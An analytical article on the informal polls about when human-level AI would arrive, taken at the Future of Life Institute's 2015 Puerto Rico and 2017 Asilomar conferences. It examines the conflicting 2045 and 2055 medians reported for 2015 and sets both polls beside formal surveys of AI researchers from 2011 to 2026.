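# Polls on when human-level AI would arrive, taken at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 and 2017 conferences

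## The 2015 Puerto Rico poll and its two published medians

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of artificial intelligence. AI researchers there answered an informal poll on when human-level AI would arrive. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated page on FLI's website, gives the median answer as 2045, while Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives it as 2055. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and FLI's president. Both sources say that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

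FLI was less than a year old at the time. Tegmark founded it in the spring of 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to a first brainstorming session at Tegmark's house. Tegmark reports that they broadly agreed the first major goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream, meaning research on how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The conference was part of that effort and was meant to bring leading AI researchers together.

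### What the forecast was about

People use "human-level AI" in several senses, so Tegmark includes a table of definitions in the book. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the "ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans" and treats human-level AI as a synonym. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond human level. Because the definition of AGI covers any cognitive task, a system that matches people at ninety-nine tasks in a hundred still falls short.

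A forecaster's 50% year is the first year by which they think human-level AI is at least as likely as not to exist. Someone who answers 2045 still sees close to even odds that it will arrive later, perhaps much later, so the answer is not a prediction that it will arrive in 2045. Two people could give the same 50% year even if one puts nearly all the probability between 2040 and 2050 and the other thinks 2025 and 2150 are both quite possible.

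The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people answer 2030, 2040, 2045, 2100 and 2300, the median is 2045 and the average is 2103. If the last person says 3000 instead, the average rises to 2243 but the median doesn't change. That makes the median a sensible choice for forecasts like these, since a few answers of "hundreds of years" would make the average much later. But the median doesn't show how late those answers are or how much people disagree. Five people who answered 2043, 2044, 2045, 2046 and 2047 would have the same median as the first five, even though their answers are much closer together.

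### The meeting in San Juan

The conference, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it aimed to identify research directions that would help people get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. Tegmark admits that it was hard to get eminent researchers to a meeting on a controversial subject run by outsiders they did not know. To attract them, FLI chose a beach resort in January, made attendance free with Tallinn's funding, and picked the least alarming title it could think of. It also worked with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who helped recruit other leading figures to the organising committee, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

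On the Saturday morning of the conference, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), gave an overview talk called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" A three-hour session with the same title followed on the Sunday, with short talks by Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, and then a panel. The organisers wanted the speakers to discuss whether human-level AI would happen, when, and by what route. Neither the programme nor FLI's account of the conference mentions a poll, though one would have fitted naturally into that session. It would be useful to know when the poll was taken, because people who answered after a morning of talks on the subject may have given different answers from those they would have given on arrival.

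Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put attendance at roughly 70 researchers. The Future of Life Institute's caption to the group photograph names 79 people, not all of whom worked on AI. The biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) cover machine-learning researchers such as Sutton, Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google. They also cover the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robin Hanson, two law professors, Google's general counsel, several investors, the novelist Vernor Vinge, Elon Musk and FLI's own organisers.

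Tegmark describes the poll as one of "the AI researchers" at the meeting. Taken literally, that group was a good deal smaller than 79 people, and it is unclear who belonged to it. It may or may not have included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had just published a book on superintelligence; Nate Soares, who worked on the mathematics of keeping smarter-than-human systems in line with human interests; and Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science.

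Two of the best-known sceptics, Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks, seem not to have attended, since neither is in the photograph caption or among the biographies. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, is known for comparing fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brooks, a roboticist, told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. The answers of "hundreds of years or more" therefore presumably came from less outspoken people.

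FLI did not announce the meeting beforehand or invite reporters. When Popular Science asked afterwards for a complete list of attendees, FLI refused to provide one, though it later posted the attendees' biographies. The discussions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. FLI applied a stricter version, under which nobody's talks or statements would be shared outside the meeting without that person's permission.

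These rules only partly explain why so little of the poll is on record. They protect individuals, but a count or anonymous chart of the answers would not have identified anyone, and Tegmark did publish a median. The poll may just have seemed minor at the time. The meeting led to an open letter on research priorities, which more than eight thousand people eventually signed, and the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) also reported a $10 million donation from Musk for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial.

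### 2045 or 2055

Tegmark writes that a number of surveys have asked AI researchers how many years from now they think human-level AI will exist with at least 50% probability, and that the Puerto Rico poll was "such a poll". This description is the closest thing to a published version of the poll's question. Because it covers the surveys in general, the wording people heard or read in Puerto Rico may have been different.

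FLI repeats the 2045 figure on a longer web page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the myths text and adds one more statement about the poll.

| Where | Date | Median | Other statements about the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, myths page | None given | 2045 | Some guessed hundreds of years or more |
| Future of Life Institute, benefits and risks page | None given | 2045 | The same; also, most guessed before 2060 |
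| Tegmark, *Life 3.0*, chapter 1 | 2017 | 2055 | Some guessed hundreds of years or more |

The two medians appear in almost identical sentences. The website has "human-level AI" where the book has "human-level AGI", but these mean the same thing under Tegmark's definitions. The website's myths page is unsigned, but it shares most of its text with the book chapter, including a first-person remark of sympathy for Brooks, so Tegmark very probably wrote both. This makes it less likely that the medians differ because two people remembered the result differently.

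The dates do not show which figure came later. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presented *Life 3.0* as a new book in August 2017. The reading list on the myths page includes that book and talks from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, so somebody edited the page in 2017 or later, but the sentence about the poll could be older than the reading list. The statement that most researchers guessed "before 2060" fits either median. It favours 2055 only faintly, because somebody with 2045 in mind might have picked an earlier cut-off.

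Neither Tegmark nor FLI appears to have published a correction or an explanation, so any account of why the two medians differ is a guess.

The simplest guess is that one digit was mistyped, and either median could be the wrong one. A mistake about the starting year would not explain the difference, since thirty years counted from 2017 instead of 2015 gives 2047. The two medians may also cover different sets of people, for instance everyone who answered in one case and only the AI researchers in the other. The figures are thirty and forty years from the meeting, as one would expect if people answered in decades. In a small group that answers in decades, removing a few answers can move the median by ten years. Suppose nine people answered 20, 20, 30, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 300 years. The median is 30, or 2045. If the two people who said 20 are removed, perhaps because they are not AI researchers,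 the median becomes 40, or 2055. The handling of "never" answers could have a similar effect, since dropping them pulls the median earlier.

The ten-year difference between the two medians matters little for a rough picture of expert opinion in 2015. Both put even odds of human-level AI a few decades away, not far from the combined median of 2040 that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom obtained in 2012–13, as reported in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. But not knowing which median is correct makes it much harder to tell whether opinion had changed by FLI's second poll, at Asilomar in 2017.

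### What Tegmark used the poll to show

Tegmark cites the poll in a passage that argues against certainty that superhuman AI will arrive this century, and against certainty that it won't. Against the first, Tegmark cites a record of over-promising, including the proposal for a 1956 study at Dartmouth College, in which founders of the field hoped for a significant advance on machine language use, abstraction and self-improvement in a single summer. Against the second, Tegmark cites a record of misplaced scepticism, including Ernest Rutherford calling nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The passage then turns to surveys of AI researchers. Tegmark does not present the poll's median as a forecast to rely on, and concludes from all the surveys that the leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know."

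This argument depends on the spread of answers, not the median. With some people at a few decades and others at several centuries, a median of 2045 would support it as well as one of 2055. The inference is reasonable, though a little quick. Wide disagreement shows that the field had no shared method for answering the question, but not that every answer was equally uninformed. A few participants may have had much better reasons than the rest. Also, the poll question was about human-level AI, while Tegmark's heading is about when machines will greatly exceed human level, which is superintelligence. Someone who expected superintelligence within months of human-level AI could have given the same answer as someone who expected a gap of a century.

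On its benefits and risks page, the Future of Life Institute uses the same poll to argue that it is prudent to start safety research now, since most of the researchers guessed a date before 2060 and the research may take decades. This argument uses the middle of the range of answers, while the myths passage uses the extremes. The two are compatible, because a person can have no idea of the date and still think 2060 is near enough to prepare for. But someone who reads only one of the pages will get a rather different impression of what the researchers in Puerto Rico thought than someone who reads only the other.

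### What is missing

Neither Tegmark nor FLI seems to have published the number of respondents, the exact question, or the distribution of the answers. It is also unclear how the organisers collected the answers and whether respondents could say "never".

The lack of a definition may be the most serious of these gaps. The definitions in *Life 3.0* date from 2017, and there is no sign that people in Puerto Rico had them in front of them. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist on the organising committee, told Popular Science that month that the mainstream AI community expected human-level intelligence in 10 or 20 years, but added that this did not mean all aspects of intelligence. Selman thought computers might reach human level in speech and vision, but was much less sure that they would become great programmers or mathematicians, where the barriers might be fundamental. A person with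 those views could answer "fifteen years" or "possibly never" to the same question, depending on what "human-level" meant.

Other evidence suggests that the very long answers were serious. For some years, Robin Hanson had been informally asking AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. AI Impacts records that in 2015 Francesca Rossi answered 10% for constraint reasoning and Margaret Boden answered 5% for no particular subfield. Both were at the Puerto Rico meeting, though Hanson may have asked them on another occasion. At a steady 10% every twenty years, getting all the way to human ability would take 200 years, and at 5% it would take 400. These are extrapolations, which Rossi and Boden may not have accepted as forecasts.

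Later researchers have had little information about the FLI polls. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list last updated in January 2024, covers 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI and gives the number of participants for most of them. It includes Hanson's conversations with about ten people but not the FLI polls.

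## The 2017 Asilomar poll and whether opinion had shifted

At FLI's second AI conference, held at Asilomar in January 2017, the median guess for when human-level AI would arrive was 2047. The figure comes from one sentence in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*. Tegmark writes that about half of the AI experts in Puerto Rico guessed it would happen by 2055, and that at a follow-up conference two years later "this had dropped to 2047". He doesn't name the follow-up there, but in the epilogue he calls Asilomar the sequel to Puerto Rico. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers also produced a median of 2047, but this is a coincidence, since the book came out six years earlier.

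As with the first poll, FLI seems not to have published the question, the number of respondents or the spread of answers. It published much more about another survey at the same meeting, in which attendees voted on principles for AI development. Tegmark explains that FLI kept only the principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. He reports that a favourite, which warned against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would be conscious, narrowly failed with 88%.

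### The meeting

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January, straight after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. Conn (2017) reports in *Beneficial AI 2017* that the Saturday morning session was about whether human-level AI would happen, "and if so, when and how". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, gave talks, and a panel of eight followed. The workshop had already included one panel on whether people would ever build human-level AI and another on prediction.

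Conn does not mention a poll on dates, so the timing of the 2017 poll is as unclear as that of the 2015 poll. The timing could matter more in 2017, because anyone who answered after that session had just listened to Kurzweil, who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029.

### What attendees said about superintelligence

There is no sign that FLI polled the Asilomar attendees on how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. Only a recorded panel survives, from the Saturday afternoon session "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", which Tegmark moderated. The nine panellists were Hassabis, Kurzweil, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris.

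All nine thought superintelligence was possible, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. They were then asked whether it would happen, and could answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". Marketing AI Institute reports that everyone said yes except Musk, who was joking, and Bostrom, who said "probably", while The Next Web (2017) reports that all nine said yes and Musk only pretended to disagree. Harris added that a catastrophe could prevent it. Tegmark writes in the epilogue that they all agreed superintelligence would probably be developed.

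Several panellists expected some years between human-level AI and superintelligence, while others expected days. Musk thought that an AI as clever as the most inventive human might overtake humanity as a whole within days. The predictions that Big Think says "ranged from days to years" were estimates of this gap. They look like arrival dates because the article gives them right after saying that such an AI is just a matter of when. Neither account gives any panellist's date for human-level AI.

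Two of the remarks also bear on the polls about dates. Selman expected AI to pass human level in some areas well before others. If he is right, an AI that met Tegmark's definition by matching people at every cognitive task would already be far ahead of them at many. The gap to superintelligence could then be short because the bar for human-level AI is so high. Kurzweil pointed out that people stop calling something AI once machines can do it, and predicted that AGI will have existed for a few years by the time the controversy over it settles. Two people who expect the same events could therefore give a pollster different years.

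The near-unanimity on the panel is weak evidence of opinion at the wider meeting, because FLI chose the panelists and they included Bostrom, Musk, Russell and Tallinn, who were among the best-known people worried about superintelligence. LeCun and Andrew Ng, who were much less worried, attended Asilomar but were not on the panel.

### No sign of a third poll

FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference specifically about AGI. It surveyed participants again, but the questions Gronlund (2019) describes in *Beneficial AGI 2019* were about goals. The organisers built panels around the points of greatest disagreement, including whether to build superintelligence at all, who or what should be in control, and whether AGI should be conscious. On the last morning everyone voted electronically on which actions to prioritise. Neither Gronlund nor Kumar (2019), in *FLI January, 2019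 Newsletter*, mentions a poll on when AGI would arrive. This is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because FLI's web page on Asilomar also omits the 2017 poll.

### Earlier, later or no change

With only two polls, any claim about a trend depends on the 2015 median, for which FLI's website gives 2045 and Tegmark's book 2055.

| 2015 median | 2017 median | Change in the date | Years ahead, 2015 | Years ahead, 2017 |
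|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2055 | 2047 | 8 years earlier | 40 | 30 |
| 2045 | 2047 | 2 years later | 30 | 30 |

If 2055 is the correct figure for the 2015 poll, the predicted date had moved eight years earlier by 2017, and the expected wait had fallen by ten years, two of which had passed between the polls. If 2045 is correct, the predicted date had moved two years later, and the typical expert expected a wait of thirty years at both meetings.

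In chapter 4, Tegmark gives 2055 again, as in chapter 1, and describes the move to 2047 as a drop, which makes no sense if the first median was 2045. So the book's figure is not a typing error in a single sentence. Tegmark could still have worked from a wrong number in some notes, but 2055 now seems more likely to be right, and the typing error, if there was one, more likely happened on the website.

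Rounding makes even the larger shift less impressive. If people answered in whole decades, as the two 2015 figures suggest, a drop from 40 years to 30 is normally the smallest possible change in the median.

### How easily chance could produce the shift

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people answered each poll and that their answers were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 25 years, so about two-thirds fell within 25 years of the middle. The standard error of each median, meaning its typical error from chance in who was sampled, would be about 1.25 × 25/√50, or 4.4 years. If the two medians were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times as large, or about 6.3 years.

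On these assumptions, two polls of a field whose opinion had not changed would give medians eight or more years apart about one time in five, and two or more years apart about three times in four. Each poll would need nearly 120 respondents for an eight-year shift to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the caption to the Puerto Rico photograph names only 79 people.

The real answers were not bell-shaped, since some were hundreds of years. How steady a median is depends on how tightly the answers cluster around it. Apart from the rounding, the medians would be steadier than in the example if most people said 30 or 40 years, and less steady if the answers were thinly spread from 10 years to 100. If people who answered both polls gave similar answers each time, the two medians would tend to move together, and a difference of eight years would be harder to attribute to chance.

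The larger problem is that this calculation treats the respondents as a random sample of AI researchers. They were people who had accepted an invitation from FLI, and FLI invited a rather different group in 2017.

### Who was at Asilomar

Asilomar was about twice the size of the first meeting. The caption in *Life 3.0* and Conn's list of people missing from the photograph together name nearly 160 attendees. Just under 50 of them also appear in the Puerto Rico caption, including Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Richard Sutton, Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich, Ilya Sutskever, Russell, Selman, Bostrom, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano. So more than two-thirds of the people at Asilomar had not been at the first meeting, or at least were not in its photograph.

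The newcomers' views varied. Ng and LeCun did not think human-level AI was close, while Kurzweil expected it sooner than almost anyone. Other newcomers included Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Peter Norvig of Google, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and several young AI safety researchers. Robin Hanson, whose informal interviews had suggested very slow progress, is on neither Asilomar list. Nobody can tell from the names alone whether the group had become more or less optimistic, or which of these people FLI counted as AI experts.

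This kind of turnover can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, in another invented example, that five people at the first meeting answered 2035, 2045, 2055, 2065 and 2115, for a median of 2055. At the second meeting, all five repeat their answers, and four newcomers answer 2030, 2040, 2047 and 2060. The median of the nine answers is 2047.

Polls at other AI conferences show how much results can depend on who attends. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth study, 41% of respondents said that computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays a warning that many respondents were probably students, and that some may have read the question as partly about machine consciousness. Five years later, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed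 two questions to people who had attended AGI-11, a conference for researchers trying to build AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, 60 of the more than 200 people registered replied, and nearly half of those who replied expected AGI before 2030. Future Timeline (2018) reports that at the 2018 Human-Level AI conference (HLAI), nearly 40% of those polled expected AGI within five to ten years, 28% within two decades, and 2% never.

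These polls differ in their questions and years as well as their audiences, which makes them hard to compare. In 2018, researchers avoided most of this problem by surveying attendees of three conferences in a single year with the same questions. The conferences were HLAI and two large mainstream meetings, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The survey covered when AI would be able to automate various percentages of the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecast across all respondents was a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years, and the same chance for 99% in 50 years. Every forecast differed by conference to a statistically significant degree, and HLAI attendees gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

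People who travel to a conference on human-level AI are more likely than most to think it is near, and some of the people at FLI's meetings were from that group. This selection effect could make both of FLI's medians earlier than the whole field's. It would distort the comparison between the two medians only if it was stronger at one meeting, which is quite possible because so many of the attendees changed.

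### AlphaGo and other reasons for a real change

Some experts may really have changed their minds. In March 2016, between the two meetings, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many researchers had thought such a win was about a decade off, and they could reasonably wonder whether their other forecasts were too late as well. Google also switched its translation service to neural networks that autumn, and ordinary users noticed the jump in quality.

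AlphaGo's victory, however, was better evidence of progress in games than of progress toward human-level AI. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a board that both players can see, and a program can improve by playing itself millions of times. Most human work has none of these features. A researcher could be astonished by the match and still think that the hard problems, such as common sense or learning from a few examples, were as far from being solved as before. And if the first median was really 2045, the typical answer stayed at thirty years, so there was no shift in opinion to attribute to AlphaGo.

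People also felt freer to speak openly by 2017. Tegmark writes that the Asilomar principles, which refer openly to superintelligence and existential risk, could not have been adopted in Puerto Rico, where the scariest word in the open letter was "pitfalls". A researcher who privately thought human-level AI was 25 years away may have been more willing to say so in 2017, when the subject was more respectable. That would make the median estimate earlier without any change in belief, though the effect would be smaller if the poll was anonymous.

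The surest way to tell whether opinion has shifted, rather than just the mix of attendees, is to ask the same people twice. The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* collected forecasts from 49 machine-learning researchers twice, three years apart, so each person's answers could be compared. A similar number of people attended both FLI conferences, though not all of them were AI researchers. FLI has not published a comparison of their answers, and it may not have recorded who gave which answer.

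## How the polls compare with surveys of AI researchers, 2011 to 2026

In the expert surveys closest in time to the FLI meetings, the year by which human-level AI had an estimated 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to the mid-2060s. All the FLI medians fall within that range. But in the two surveys with the most published AI researchers, in 2016 and early 2017, the year was 2061, later than in either FLI poll.

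### Surveys from 2011 to early 2017

The FLI polls had a close precedent in January 2011, when the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave participants at its Winter Intelligence conference a short form about the future of AI. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 35 people returned it, about 41% of those asked, and that the median year by which they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance was 2050. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Tegmark's later definition of AGI. Among those who gave a year, a quarter said 2040 or earlier, a quarter said 2080 or later, and one person said 3050. Two others thought it would never happen. Only eight people named AI or robotics as their main field. Sandberg and Bostrom also noticed that respondents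 usually rounded to whole decades, which makes it more likely that people in Puerto Rico did the same.

The well-known figure of 2040 comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom emailed a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got answers from 170 of 549 people. Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to carry out most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The median was 2040 for the 72 respondents from two Oxford conferences on AGI, 2048 for 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 both for 26 members of the Greek AI association and for 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors. The combined median was 2040, largely because the AGI conferences supplied over 40% of the answers.

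Oren Etzioni, who later attended Asilomar, wanted to know what more mainstream researchers thought. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) answered his single question, about when superintelligence would arrive, in March 2016. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The median answer is therefore after 2041, but the survey doesn't show how long after. Every FLI median is also later than 2041, and human-level AI should come before superintelligence, so the results don't conflict.

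Etzioni took the answers as evidence against Bostrom's warnings. Stuart Russell, who attended both FLI meetings, had chosen "more than 25 years" but was still concerned about the risks. He and Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

Two months after Etzioni's survey, the research project AI Impacts and its academic partners began a much larger one. They invited all 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, responded. They forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance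 within 45 years, or by 2061. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those from North America in 74.

The survey closest in time to the Asilomar meeting opened 12 days after the meeting closed. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used Müller and Bostrom's definition and got a median of 2061 from 200 authors at AI conferences and 2065 from 101 robotics experts. Readers of a news article about a poker-playing program gave a median of 2039, almost the same as the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The 2061 figure is less precise than it looks, because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2050 to 2075 and Walsh estimated the median by interpolating between the two.

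### Surveys since 2017

The year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving stayed almost the same for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a late 2019 survey of authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML meetings. It got 524 responses, a rate of 20%, of which 296 were usable for the forecasts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and the 50% year was again 2060.

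*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, gave answers much like everyone else's, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

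The 2026 results differ widely. In February, 59 leaders and thinkers at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about risks to humanity's survival, gave a median of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. This is the closest recent parallel to an FLI poll, since the respondents were guests at a meeting on the dangers of AI, with the selection effects that brings. However, FLI's respondents were AI researchers, while this group came mainly from AI safety. Their answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, so the latest equals the earlier of the two medians published for Puerto Rico.

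The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 expert members, gave a much later date in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

Two other recent results come from groups that are not samples of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which is nearly the definition in *Life 3.0*. FLI supported a survey of national security professionals, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years,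 according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | Respondents | Answers (response rate) | What they were dating | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, January 2011 | Conference participants | 35 (about 41%) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
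| **FLI, Puerto Rico, January 2015** | AI researchers at the meeting | Not published | Human-level AI, exact wording not published | 2045 or 2055 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | AAAI fellows | 80 (41%) | Superintelligence | After 2041 |
| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| **FLI, Asilomar, January 2017** | AI experts at the meeting | Not published | Human-level AI, exact wording not published | 2047 |
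| Walsh, January–February 2017 | AI conference authors | 200 (not given) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524, of which 296 used (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
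| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | AI safety leaders | 59 (not given) | Over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Panel of over 300 | Over 90% of non-physical tasks in each non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

### All tasks or all occupations

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

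An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they can do everything a surgeon or a plumber does, so full automation of occupations should come no later than HLMI. But respondents' answers put it 69 years later. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so the groups should have held similar views on average, and the gap must come mainly from differences between the questions.

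One possible cause is the questions that came first. People who got the occupation question first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then had to think of a job that would be among the last automated and estimate a date for that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, while the other group had only the phrase "every task". The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption also appeared only in the task version. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, which was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

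This makes it hard to believe that most researchers have a settled date in mind. Answers to an informal poll are especially easy to sway, because a passing remark from the person asking could have the same influence as those preliminary questions. The possible eight-year shift between Puerto Rico and Asilomar is small compared with a gap of 69 years.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. In 2023, respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when asked the first way and 34 years away when asked the second way. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The FLI question, as Tegmark describes it, took the first form, so the fairest 2023 figure to compare with the FLI polls is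 about 2040, not 2047.

### Other reasons the years are not comparable

An AI system that can do all office work but can't fit a pipe could meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work, and arguably Tegmark's, which covers cognitive tasks. It would not be HLMI in the AI Impacts sense, which means a machine that can do every task, including physical ones. Müller and Bostrom used the same abbreviation for a machine that could handle most professions. One respondent at the 2026 summit said that their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question had been only about computer jobs.

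All else being equal, a stricter definition should produce a later date, but surveys usually differ in other ways too. Walsh's survey and Müller and Bostrom's survey used the same definition and got answers 21 years apart, so in that case the choice of respondents, or the years between the surveys, mattered more than the definition.

The calculations also differ. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. For the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year the average reached 50%. Suppose three people give 2030, 2050 and 2150 as their 50% years, so the median is 2050. If they put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the average is 45%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after 2050. When *Forecasting AI Progress*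 applied a different method to the 2016 data, the result changed from 2061 to 2058.

LEAP's median is the one that needs the most care to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the 50% that experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. An unconditional LEAP median would therefore be around 2057, though combining group medians in this way is rough. The panel might also take some years to agree that AGI had arrived, which would make the date later than the arrival.

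### What the formal surveys recorded

The AI Impacts surveys began with a list of everyone eligible to take part, which for 2016 was every author at two named conferences. Researchers can use such a list to calculate a response rate and check who is missing. Grace and colleagues compared their respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. The two groups could still have held different opinions, and four in five of those invited did not answer. But nobody can make even this limited check on the FLI polls.

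The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who had not responded, and three answered. Those three showed no clear tendency towards later dates, but they were too few to show whether non-respondents in general expected later dates.

Formal surveys also fix the wording and ask for more than one probability. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, which the 2047 figure alone doesn't show. The FLI medians come with no 10% date, so we can't tell how much probability people in Puerto Rico put on the 2020s.

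Publishing the details also makes mistakes easier to find. An older list of surveys by AI Impacts gives 2040 as the median for the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their paper gives 2050, and the list's numbers for that group are actually those for all four groups combined. The two medians for Puerto Rico also differ by ten years, but there is no paper to check them against.

### Where the FLI medians fall

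If the 2015 median was 2045, the researchers in Puerto Rico were closer to Müller and Bostrom's combined group than to the wider field. They expected human-level AI five years earlier than the most cited authors surveyed in 2013 and 16 years earlier than the conference authors surveyed in 2016. Both FLI meetings would then have predicted earlier dates than the wider field, by a similar amount.

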